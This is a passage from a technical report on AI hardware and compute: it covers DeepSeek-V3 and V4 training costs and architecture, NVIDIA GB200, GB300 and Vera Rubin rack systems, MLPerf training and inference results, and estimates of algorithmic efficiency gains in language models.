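The main training run used 2.664 million GPU-hours to process 14.8 trillion tokens. Extending the context to 128,000 tokens took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour to get a cost of $5.576 million.

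DeepSeek says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. At V3's training speed, the larger FP8 test would have used about 110,000 GPU-hours to process a trillion tokens. A BF16 run for comparison would have used at least as many, so together they could have added about 8% to the official total. The total also excludes salaries and the R1-series reasoning model whose answers DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

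*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt DeepSeek's training numbers. The GPU-hours reported for the main run are at least plausible. At 250 billion FLOPs per token, the run needed 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is 39% of what H800s could do in 2.664 million hours at their 16-bit peak. That matches the utilisation Zhao and colleagues measured separately and falls within the 35–50% that NVIDIA's engineers consider healthy. Utilisation is only about 20% relative to the H800's FP8 peak, which is twice as high.

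The same paper compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times as many GPU hours as V3. Meta trained on about as many tokens as DeepSeek, but each token took 9.8 times as many FLOPs. V3's lower compute per token therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference.

### Did scarce hardware cause the innovations?

DeepSeek's chief executive has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Many commentators have concluded that the bans forced DeepSeek to innovate. If so, its new ideas should address limits that the export rules tightened and should not have appeared earlier at companies without those limits.

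| Design choice | Hardware limit it addresses | Did the export rules tighten it? | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | total compute | yes, by limiting the number of GPUs | Google, 2017 and 2021 |
| Multi-head latent attention | memory bandwidth and capacity | no | shared keys and values, 2019 and 2023 |
| FP8 training | total compute, memory capacity | yes, by limiting the number of GPUs | NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, 2022 |
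| Multi-token prediction | memory bandwidth in decode | no | Meta, 2024, and related work from 2020 |
| DualPipe | interconnect bandwidth | yes | Chimera, 2021, and zero-bubble pipelines, 2023 |
| Limit of four servers per token | interconnect bandwidth | yes | a similar limit in DeepSeek-V2, 2024 |

Most of the basic ideas behind DeepSeek-V3 came from companies with plenty of hardware. Google published work on mixtures of experts several years before the export rules. Meta's researchers, whose work on multi-token prediction inspired DeepSeek's, had access to H100s. NVIDIA, which has plenty of its own chips, has since trained Nemotron 3 Ultra as a mixture of experts with multi-token prediction modules and 4-bit arithmetic.

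Latent attention is DeepSeek's most original contribution, but it addresses memory bandwidth, the limit that the export rules affected least. The H800 reads its own memory about as fast as an H100, and any company that serves long conversations has a reason to shrink the KV cache. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also compresses its cache, but Moonshot is under the same export rules, so its choice is weak evidence about whether chip scarcity was needed to prompt this work.

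Scarcity better explains how far DeepSeek took existing ideas. Meta could train a dense model with 405 billion weights in 2024, but DeepSeek could not have done so in a reasonable time, because its 2,048 H800s would have needed about 21 months to match Meta's GPU-hours. Alibaba, however, faced the same export rules and still made its 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 dense, so scarcity did not determine the choice of architecture.

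The limit of four servers per token and the programming behind DualPipe are the clearest responses to the H800's slower links. With faster links, DeepSeek would have had much less reason to restrict which experts a token could use or to reserve 15% of the chip for communication. Both measures are mostly engineering solutions to a problem that other companies could avoid by buying H100s.

### What the V4 models kept and changed

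In 2026 DeepSeek released two V4 models, one larger than V3 and one smaller, each with a context of one million tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, 13 billion of them active. Both keep V3's mixture of experts with minor changes and its multi-token prediction module unchanged.

The largest change is that two new attention methods, alternating from layer to layer, replace latent attention. Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one. A small scoring network then picks the 1,024 most relevant merged entries for each new token in V4-Pro, or 512 in V4-Flash, and the model attends only to those. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry, which leaves about 7,800 merged entries for a text of one million tokens, and attends to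 all of them. Both methods also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most.

DeepSeek estimates that at one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 10% of the KV cache and 27% of the FLOPs per token of its predecessor, V3.2. V4-Pro's cache is also about 2% of what grouped-query attention with eight sets of keys and values would need, or about 5 GB across the model's 61 layers. At the same length, V3's cache of 70 kB per token would take up 70 GB, most of an H800's memory.

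V4 dropped the limit of four servers per token. DeepSeek says it redesigned how it splits work among GPUs to keep training efficient without the limit. V4's experts also need less communication than V3's. Each token uses six routed experts instead of eight, and V4-Pro's experts are 1.5 times as wide, so a GPU does more arithmetic for each token it receives.

DeepSeek-V4 overlaps communication with computation more finely than V3 did. V3 overlapped the work of two batches, while V4 divides the experts in a layer into small groups, and a GPU starts computing each group as soon as its tokens arrive. For general inference, this was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong code without the overlap. DeepSeek tested it on both NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips.

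The report gives a rule for how much bandwidth is enough. An expert of width d does 6 × h × d FLOPs for a token vector of length h, and the GPUs exchange 3 × h bytes, which works out to 2d FLOPs per byte sent. For V4-Pro, whose experts are 3,072 wide, that is 6,144 FLOPs per byte. By this rule, a chip with the H800's FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s would need about 320 GB/s. The H800's NVLink can send only 200 GB/s in each direction, while the H100's can send 450 GB/s. Bandwidth beyond what the rule requires brings little benefit, and DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for this balance instead of raising bandwidth without limit.

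V4 also trains most of its weights with a new optimiser, Muon, and its wider residual connections add 6.7% to the time of an overlapped pipeline stage. DeepSeek stores the experts' weights in FP4, which saves memory but not yet compute, because existing chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8.

V4's training was less stable than V3's, which never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's loss to unusually large numbers in the expert layers, which the selection of experts seemed to make worse. It clipped those numbers and, whenever the loss jumped, temporarily used a slightly older copy of the weights to choose experts. Training steps were about 20% slower while it used the older copy.

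V4-Flash has about a third as many active weights as V3.2 but outperformed it on most of DeepSeek's tests of the base models. V4-Flash scored 68.3% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 65.5% for V3.2, but it scored lower on the coding test BigCodeBench, with 56.8% compared with 63.9%. DeepSeek credits the gains to better training data as well as the new architecture and training methods, so the comparison does not show how much the architecture contributed.

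DeepSeek changed the design again in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer network, split into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder, that uses a second version of compressed sparse attention. All 40 layers still use the company's standard mixture of experts.

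## Rack-sized systems from GB200 NVL72 to Vera Rubin

DeepSeek spread V3's experts over servers that could exchange only 50 GB/s per GPU, which capped each user at 67 tokens per second. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 relieves that limit by connecting all 72 Blackwell GPUs in a rack to one another over NVLink, through a copper backplane instead of the ordinary network. The GB300 NVL72 followed with B300 chips, and cloud companies began running the third version, Vera Rubin NVL72, in 2026.

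### Why experts need fast links

A company that serves a mixture-of-experts model must decide how many GPUs to spread the experts over. With few GPUs, each one reads many experts from memory and uses each expert for only a handful of tokens. Spreading the experts over many GPUs reduces how much each one reads, but almost every token then has to travel to another chip and back in every layer.

Suppose a company serves DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit weights and 32 users per GPU. In a server with eight B200s, each GPU holds 32 of a layer's 256 experts, or 1.4 GB. Reading them at 8 TB/s takes 176 microseconds per layer and 10 milliseconds over the 58 expert layers, so no user can get more than about 98 tokens per second. In a 72-GPU rack, each GPU holds at most four experts per layer, and reading them takes 1.3 milliseconds over all 58 layers. The rack also pools 2,304 users instead of 256, so each expert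 processes 72 tokens at a time instead of eight.

The company could get the same effect by linking nine eight-GPU servers, but eight-ninths of the tokens would have to leave their server. Over a 50 GB/s network, V3's exchanges take at least 14.8 milliseconds per token, more than the 10 milliseconds of reading that linking the servers would save. Over the rack's NVLink, which carries 900 GB/s in each direction, the exchanges take about 0.8 milliseconds.

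| System | GPUs joined by NVLink | NVLink per GPU, each direction | Network per GPU, each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

The GB200 rack, the GB300 rack and an eight-GPU B200 server all give each GPU the same NVLink speed. The GB200 rack's advantage over the server is that it connects more GPUs at that speed. Rubin is faster because each GPU has 36 links instead of 18, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a blog post on the rack's specifications.

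Under DeepSeek's rule for V4-Pro of 6,144 FLOPs per byte sent, a B200 running at its 8-bit peak needs about 810 GB/s of interconnect bandwidth. NVLink can supply that, but a 50 GB/s network is about 16 times too slow.

### Training costs on H100s and GB200 racks

*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) has the most detailed public figures for the H100 systems that the racks replace. Patel and Nishball work for SemiAnalysis, a commercial analysis firm that sells subscriptions and market models. The H100 results came from NVIDIA's own cluster and benchmarking scripts, so they are probably favorable to the hardware.

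Training Llama 3 405B on 2,304 H100s reached about 54% of their peak 16-bit throughput. Patel and Nishball put the cost at $1.95 per million tokens and the energy at 8.8 joules per token, including cooling and networking. A full run of 15 trillion tokens would cost $29.1 million and use as much electricity as 3,400 American households do in a year.

The H100s' peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic, but they reached only 43% of that peak, so the shorter format made training about 1.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

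The links between GPUs limited these runs even for dense models. GPT-3 has vectors of length 12,288, so splitting each matrix across eight H100s would leave each GPU with a strip only 1,536 numbers wide and too little arithmetic for each byte it exchanges. The benchmark therefore split each matrix across four GPUs, although NVLink connected eight.

A GB200 rack cost about $3.9 million with networking and storage in 2025. Per GPU, that was 1.6 to 1.7 times as much as an H100 system, and the total cost of ownership, including electricity, was about 1.6 times as high. The rack saves money only if each GPU trains more than about 1.6 times as fast as an H100. Each GPU has 2.5 times the H100's peak 16-bit compute, so the rack breaks even at a FLOP utilisation of about 34% if the H100 reaches 54%. The GB200 also draws 1,200 watts per GPU instead of 700, so each GPU must train about 1.7 times as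 fast to break even on chip energy.

Breakdowns threatened that margin at first. Patel and Nishball reported that as of August 2025 no one had completed a very large training run on GB200 racks. The copper backplane kept failing even after long tests, and operators lacked good tools for finding the faults. One faulty link can stall a job that spans thousands of GPUs, so downtime can offset the rack's speed.

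By June 2026, NVIDIA had used 8,192 GB200 GPUs for an entry in MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. These runs last minutes, so they are weak evidence about failures over weeks of operation. Deployment is better evidence, and Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 system now combines 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 GPUs.

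### Training times in MLPerf

MLPerf added DeepSeek-V3 to its training tests in June 2026. NVIDIA entered GB200 and GB300 racks for it, so the test is more useful for comparing successive racks than for comparing racks with H100s. The table shows results from the November round, v6.1. The GB200 time is calculated from the cloud company CoreWeave's statement that its Rubin entry was 2.7 times as fast.

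| System | GPUs or TPUs | Submitted by | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 256 | CoreWeave | about 48 | 203 |
| GB300 | 256 | Google | 31.96 | 136 |
| Rubin | 256 | CoreWeave | 17.65 | 75 |
| Rubin | 256 | NVIDIA | 16.12 | 69 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | NVIDIA | 8.03 | 137 |
| Rubin | 1,024 | NVIDIA | 4.14 | 71 |
| GB300 | 8,192 | NVIDIA | 1.53 | 209 |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | 8,192 | Google | 1.70 | 232 |
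| GB300 | 10,240 | NVIDIA | 1.38 | 236 |

At 256 GPUs, the GB300 was about 1.5 times as fast as the GB200, and Rubin was nearly twice as fast as the GB300. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives a similar figure for the June round, with the GB300 up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200.

Adding GPUs becomes less efficient when it raises the total chip-hours needed for a run. Chip-hours hardly changed between 256 and 1,024 Rubin GPUs, but the GB300 needed about 70% more with 10,240 GPUs than with 1,024. Slower links between racks probably account for part of this increase, and larger batches usually need more training data to reach the same quality.

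Google connected its TPUs in large groups before NVIDIA built rack-sized systems, and they came within about 11% of the GB300 at 8,192 chips. Rack-sized systems are no longer unique to NVIDIA. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) lists competing designs from Amazon and AMD.

### Inference on eight-GPU servers and racks

Serving each user faster lowers a server's total output, so chips have to be compared at the same speed per user. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that, on the day DeepSeek released V4-Pro, a GB200 rack delivered up to five times the throughput of a B200 server at the lower speeds per user. Both systems use Blackwell chips, so the gain did not come from faster tensor cores. The rack's software also ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs, which makes it hard to say how much the links between its GPUs contributed.

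Shan and colleagues, who also work for SemiAnalysis, found that by June the GB300 rack with multi-token prediction beat every other system they tested at every speed per user. At 50 tokens per second per user, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a million output tokens cost $0.156. They attribute this to the 72-GPU group, which keeps all expert traffic on NVLink and spreads weight reads over more chips.

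NVIDIA claims much larger gains over Hopper. According to daily.dev's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data Shows NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Delivers up to 50x*, the company put the GB300 at up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt. NVIDIA's later post *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives a figure of up to 15 times for DeepSeek V4-Pro on recorded coding sessions. The gain in peak compute per watt is much smaller, at roughly 3.5 times. A GB300 does 14,000 TFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, which is 7 times the H100's 8-bit peak, and draws about twice the power.

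A ratio far above 3.5 is possible because Hopper leaves most of its compute idle during decode. At a high enough speed per user, a Hopper server can hold only a few conversations at once, so its throughput falls sharply while the rack still runs large batches. The claims may be accurate for those speeds, but an operator who serves slow background jobs should expect a much smaller ratio.

SemiAnalysis found that eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers outperformed GB200 and GB300 racks when running MiniMax M3, a Chinese open model, on recorded coding sessions. The bottleneck was the router, the program that assigns requests to GPUs, and no tested setup split long prompts across several GPUs. A rack also helps little when serving a single user, because there are no other requests to batch. For GLM-5, the best conventional result on a GB300 rack was 181 tokens per second, about half of what TileRT reached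 on eight B200s.

### Faster software on the same chips

Shan and colleagues measured V4-Pro repeatedly for 43 days after its release in April 2026. Because the chips stayed the same, their measurements show the effect of software alone.

| Hardware | Task | Period | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | GPT-3 training, 16-bit | January to December 2024 | 1.6× |
| GB300, 8,192 GPUs | DeepSeek-V3 training | June to November 2026 | 1.3× |
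| B200 | V4-Pro inference | 43 days | 1.7× |
| B300 | V4-Pro inference | under a week | 3× |
| AMD MI355X | V4-Pro inference | 26 days | over 100× |

At 50 tokens per second per user, the B200's output rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. At 2.17 kilowatts per GPU, including the data centre's overhead, each GPU's output rose from about 650 to nearly 1,100 tokens per second.

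Much of the improvement came from computing all of a GPU's experts in one kernel instead of a separate kernel for each, and from overlapping that work with the traffic between chips, as DeepSeek's own code does. On the GB300 rack, engineers also spread the experts over 16 decode GPUs instead of 8 and gave each decode group four to twelve prefill groups instead of one or two.

AMD's hundredfold gain is mostly due to a very slow start. On release day, its chip had no tuned code for several of V4's new operations, so it ran generic versions and gave each user one or two tokens per second. AMD's engineers replaced the generic versions one by one and reduced the experts' weights from 8 bits to 4.

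NVIDIA's own inference library also had a bug. One kernel assumed vectors of length 4,096, which is right for V4-Flash but not for V4-Pro, whose vectors have length 7,168. NVIDIA's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, so for more than a week the default settings produced garbage instead of an error message. SemiAnalysis supplied the fix. For weeks, a new architecture can look worse than it is because no one has written good code for it yet.

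Training software improved more slowly. H100 utilisation on GPT-3 rose from 34% to 54% during 2024, as engineers merged operations and reserved fewer processors for communication. But Llama 3 8B trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than in November 2024, nearly two years after Hopper went into mass production. The GB300 gain comes from comparing NVIDIA's June time of 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs with its November time of 1.53 minutes. Across the tests in the November round, Hardwareluxx reports gains of 20–85% for NVIDIA on unchanged hardware and about 20% for AMD.

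These gains complicate comparisons between generations. Testing a new chip with immature code understates its performance, and comparing it with an old chip's year-old result overstates its advantage.

### Vera Rubin's specifications and shipments

The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. According to Philpot's *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72*, the rack performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic for inference and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ for training, or about 50,000 and 35,000 TFLOP/s per GPU. These are 5 and 3.5 times the B200's peak, which match the speedups NVIDIA claims for inference and training, so those claims amount to ratios of peak compute.

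Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, report that each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory and about 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which is 2.8 times the B300's and slightly more than the prelaunch figure. Rubin's 4-bit ridge point is about 2,200 FLOPs per byte with the inference peak and 1,600 with the training peak, compared with 1,750 for the B300. Rubin therefore continues the long rise in ridge points only if the inference peak is realistic.

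The chip can also skip half of the numbers in a layer's output, choosing which to drop as it runs. Earlier GPUs could skip only weights that developers had already set to zero. NVIDIA has published no accuracy data, and Ibarra and colleagues doubt that half the attention scores can be dropped without losing accuracy.

Another new feature saves memory bandwidth by storing weights in fewer bits. Each block of 512 weights shares a table of eight 8-bit values, and each weight is stored as a 3-bit index into the table, which the tensor core looks up as it multiplies. Including the table, a weight takes 3.125 bits instead of NVFP4's 4.5, so the GPU could read weights about 1.4 times as fast in decode. A table shared by 512 weights may fit them less well than scaling factors shared by 16, and the effect on quality will depend on how developers choose the tables.

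Despite its new name, Rubin is similar enough to Blackwell to run kernels written for it, whereas Blackwell could not run kernels written for Hopper. Ibarra and colleagues therefore expect early software to be much better than it was for the GB200, although the fastest code will still need rewriting. They expect no improvement in memory latency.

NVIDIA shipped the first production Vera Rubin racks in the quarter that ended in October 2026. The system brought in about $20 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that racks are already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud.

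### Early measurements of Rubin

According to NVIDIA (2026), Rubin trained seven models 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as the GB300 in the November MLPerf round. The gain was largest on DeepSeek-V3 and smallest on a recommendation model and a reinforcement learning test. All of these gains were smaller than the 2.5-fold increase in peak training performance. In January, before anyone had published a measurement, the blog post on Rubin's specifications had predicted a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times.

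CoreWeave published the first inference results in July. It ran DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack. Ibarra and colleagues, who had not verified the data, point out that the baseline used software from 2025. They repeated the comparison with current Blackwell results.

| Tokens/s per user | Rubin per megawatt, against GB300 (July 2026) | Rubin per megawatt, against GB200 (2025) | Rubin per dollar, against GB200 (July 2026) | Rubin per dollar, against GB200 (2025) |
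|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 | about 2× | from under 3× | about 1.5× | just over 2× |
| 150 | between 2× and 4× | about 10× | between 1.5× and 3× | about 8× |
| 200 | about 4× | about 6× | about 3× | about 5× |
| 300 | 5.4× | GB200 cannot reach it | GB200 cannot reach it | GB200 cannot reach it |

The two per-dollar columns imply that software alone cut the GB200's cost per token by a factor of about 1.7 at 200 tokens per second. The 5.4-fold gain over the GB300 is also less impressive than it looks, because 300 tokens per second is the highest speed the GB300 can reach. Only Rubin reaches 350, at $4.18 per million output tokens.

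CoreWeave's test was also limited because it used a pre-production rack and single questions with 8,000-token prompts. Single questions favour Blackwell, since long conversations would make more use of Rubin's memory.

Schilling (2026), in *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, reports that Rubin was 2.5 to 3.7 times as fast as the GB300 in the September round of MLPerf Inference, where entries follow common rules. Rubin's power limit was 2,300 watts, against 1,400 for the GB300. Adjusted for those limits, Rubin was 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast per watt, close to Ibarra and colleagues' result at ordinary speeds.

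NVIDIA claims far larger gains for Vera Rubin. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports more than ten times the GB300's throughput per watt on agent tasks in a new MLPerf test. According to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*, that result is for Kimi K3, and MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, has not yet confirmed it. On recorded coding sessions with V4-Pro, NVIDIA claims up to 30 times, pending review by SemiAnalysis. Long prompts and high speeds per user should favour Rubin, but multiplying this figure by the earlier claim of 15 times over Hopper does not show that Rubin is 450 times as efficient, because each "up to" figure probably comes from a different point on the curve.

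### Companion chips for fast decode

NVIDIA now sells the Rubin GPU as one of seven chips that work together. Most of the others are for networking, but one, the Groq 3 LPU, is a second processor for running models. It cuts latency by using large on-chip memory and scheduling operations in advance. The seven do not include the Rubin CPX, which NVIDIA had announced for prefill.

Dedicated decode chips make an operator less flexible. SemiAnalysis argues that the owner of a GPU cluster can move capacity between prefill, ordinary decode and fast decode within hours, while a buyer of dedicated chips fixes the ratio at purchase. If fewer users than expected pay for fast answers, the dedicated chips sit idle. That risk favours GPUs with better software unless demand for the fastest service is large and steady.

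### Larger models, long contexts and reinforcement learning

The weights of a trillion-weight model can fit on far fewer than 72 GPUs. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,575 GB in NVFP4, which fits on six Rubin GPUs. Spreading one copy of K3 over 72 GPUs instead of eight raises the memory left for KV caches from about 91 GB to about 266 GB per GPU. Large mixtures of experts can also be trained without fast racks, as DeepSeek did with V3 on eight-GPU servers, but racks made such models faster to train and cheaper to serve.

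Coding agents need that cache space because they return to the same long conversation many times. When the GPUs' memory fills up, servers move caches to the CPUs' memory and then to disks. Models with recurrent layers need cache space too. Their recurrent state is small, but a server cannot rewind it to an earlier point in the text, so the server has to store copies. SemiAnalysis reports that vLLM, a popular inference program, saves K3's recurrent states every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt.

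Reinforcement learning combines both kinds of work. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Writing the answers is decode, so cheaper tokens let a lab run more attempts for the same money. MLPerf's new reinforcement learning test trains Qwen3.5, a mixture of experts with 397 billion weights. CoreWeave needed 22.78 minutes on 256 GB200 GPUs, and NVIDIA needed 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs, so four times as many newer GPUs were only 2.2 times as fast. Hardwareluxx attributes the poor scaling more to the task's communication and the difficulty of dividing up the work than to the chips.

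Google avoided some of the waiting by generating answers and updating the model at the same time. It reports that on 640 TPUs, the training chips waited less than 3% of the time and the run took 18.02 minutes.

DeepSeek gave up some speed to make reinforcement learning more stable. Ordinary GPU code adds numbers in an order that depends on the batch, so the same prompt can produce slightly different results. DeepSeek wrote kernels for V4 that keep the order the same. Its servers also log every generated token so that an interrupted answer can resume without recomputation.

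There is less public evidence that racks changed what researchers attempt than there is about their speed. The companies with the largest clusters publish little about their training, and the open models with the most detailed reports come mainly from Chinese companies under export restrictions.

Colette Kress, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer. Over the same period, rising demand led some customers to renew leases on old Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original rate, and rents for the B300 have risen by more than 60% since its introduction. A researcher who buys tokens from a hosted model can therefore run more experiments for the same money, while one who rents GPUs to train a new architecture pays more per hour.

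## How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

Better algorithms, like cheaper GPU-hours, let a researcher train a better model on the same budget. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. If new methods work equally well at every scale, researchers can find and use them on old hardware. If they help mainly in large training runs, some of what looks like algorithmic progress depends on faster GPUs.

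### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs 8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a certain loss and a method from two years later needs 2 × 10²⁰. The newer method has a gain of 4, so the compute needed has halved every year on average.

Hernandez and Brown found that by 2019, training a network to match AlexNet took 44 times less compute (cited in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, 2024). At the same FLOP utilisation, AlexNet's two gaming cards could have trained the newer network in about three hours, instead of the five to six days they took to train AlexNet.

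Few researchers can retrain a decade of language models, so Ho and colleagues estimated the gain statistically. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text, and fitted a formula of this form:

loss = A ÷ (N × gᵗ)^α + B ÷ (D × hᵗ)^β

Here N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date. The formula treats a year of progress as multiplying the model's size by g and its training data by h. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the yearly gain is g × h.

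The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. By extrapolation, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold.

Ho and colleagues were cautious about the 22,000-fold estimate. No pair of models in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain, and the extrapolation assumes that a method's gain is the same at every scale. They noted that older designs can beat the transformer in small training runs.

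### Wider estimates from 2025 and 2026

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post by one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate, compares that estimate with later ones by Scher, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by his own team. All of these estimates mainly concern pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range |
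|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, with updated data | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho's team, 2025, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher, 2025, best guess | 20× | 2–200× |
| The post's own guess, including later training stages | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges are wide because companies rarely publish their training compute. Some estimates pick a performance level and track the least compute that reaches it, which can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year.

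The statistical method assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time, but companies with more compute may also have better algorithms. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

The faster estimates are also hard to reconcile with how little models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. V3 has a mixture of experts and a different form of attention, but neither comes close to explaining an improvement that large.

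### What small experiments found

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT looked for the missing gains by experiment. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and compared how much compute each variant needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
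|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67–1.87× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sine and cosine encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer learning rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Even these modest gains overlap, so testing components one at a time exaggerates what they contributed together. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together, the individual results implied an efficiency loss of about 3.5-fold, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T.

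They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew. The comparison included transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before the transformer. For each design they fitted the formula

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for one built with the older components and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore cut the avoidable part of the loss by 19% for the modern transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The older transformer improved almost as fast as the modern one, so the changes since 2017 that the team tested gave roughly the same gain at every scale.

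The transformer improves faster with compute than the LSTM, so its advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. The table's values come from the published fits, and most are extrapolations, because the largest runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷.

| Transformer's training FLOPs | Time on one H100 at 35% of peak | FLOPs an LSTM needs for the same loss | Gain |
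|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3 seconds | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6× |
| 10¹⁸ | 48 minutes | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 90× |
| 10²⁰ | 3 days | 5 × 10²² | 540× |
| 10²² | 11 months | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3,200× |

The second row is roughly the scale of the original base transformer. In 2017, its gain over an LSTM would have been large but far smaller than the same design's gain today.

### How much of the gain came from the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues combine the gains at the compute that notable models used in 2023, about 10²² FLOPs on the trend they follow. In their revised version of November 2026, the total gain is 3,360-fold, down from 6,930-fold in the first version. Because the gains multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale. The move from recurrent networks to transformers accounts for 72% of the total, a factor of about 350, and everything else together for a factor of about 10.

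The next largest gain also depends on scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most extra compute on a larger model and little on more data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that both should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOPs, but the DeepMind rule is nearly ten times as efficient at 2 × 10²³ FLOPs.

For small models, algorithms may have improved less than hardware. The MIT team estimates that, at small scale, algorithms contributed a gain of about 20-fold and hardware about 32-fold. The hardware figure is plausible because compute per dollar for top GPUs grew by about 37% a year in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, which works out to 32-fold over eleven years.

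The total is much less certain than the finding that scale matters. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain in 2023 could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude "heroic" and notes that the team had little compute; the final experiments took three days on eight V100s. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better.

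The comparison probably understates the transformer's advantage for two other reasons. The texts were only 128 tokens long, and transformers tend to do better than recurrent networks on long texts. The comparison also counts FLOPs rather than hours, which leaves out the time a GPU loses on an LSTM's sequential steps.

The result applies to the LSTM, not to every recurrent design. Kimi K3, whose layers are mostly recurrent, was competitive with the best open models at a far larger scale than these experiments tested.

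### A growth rate that depends on the starting point

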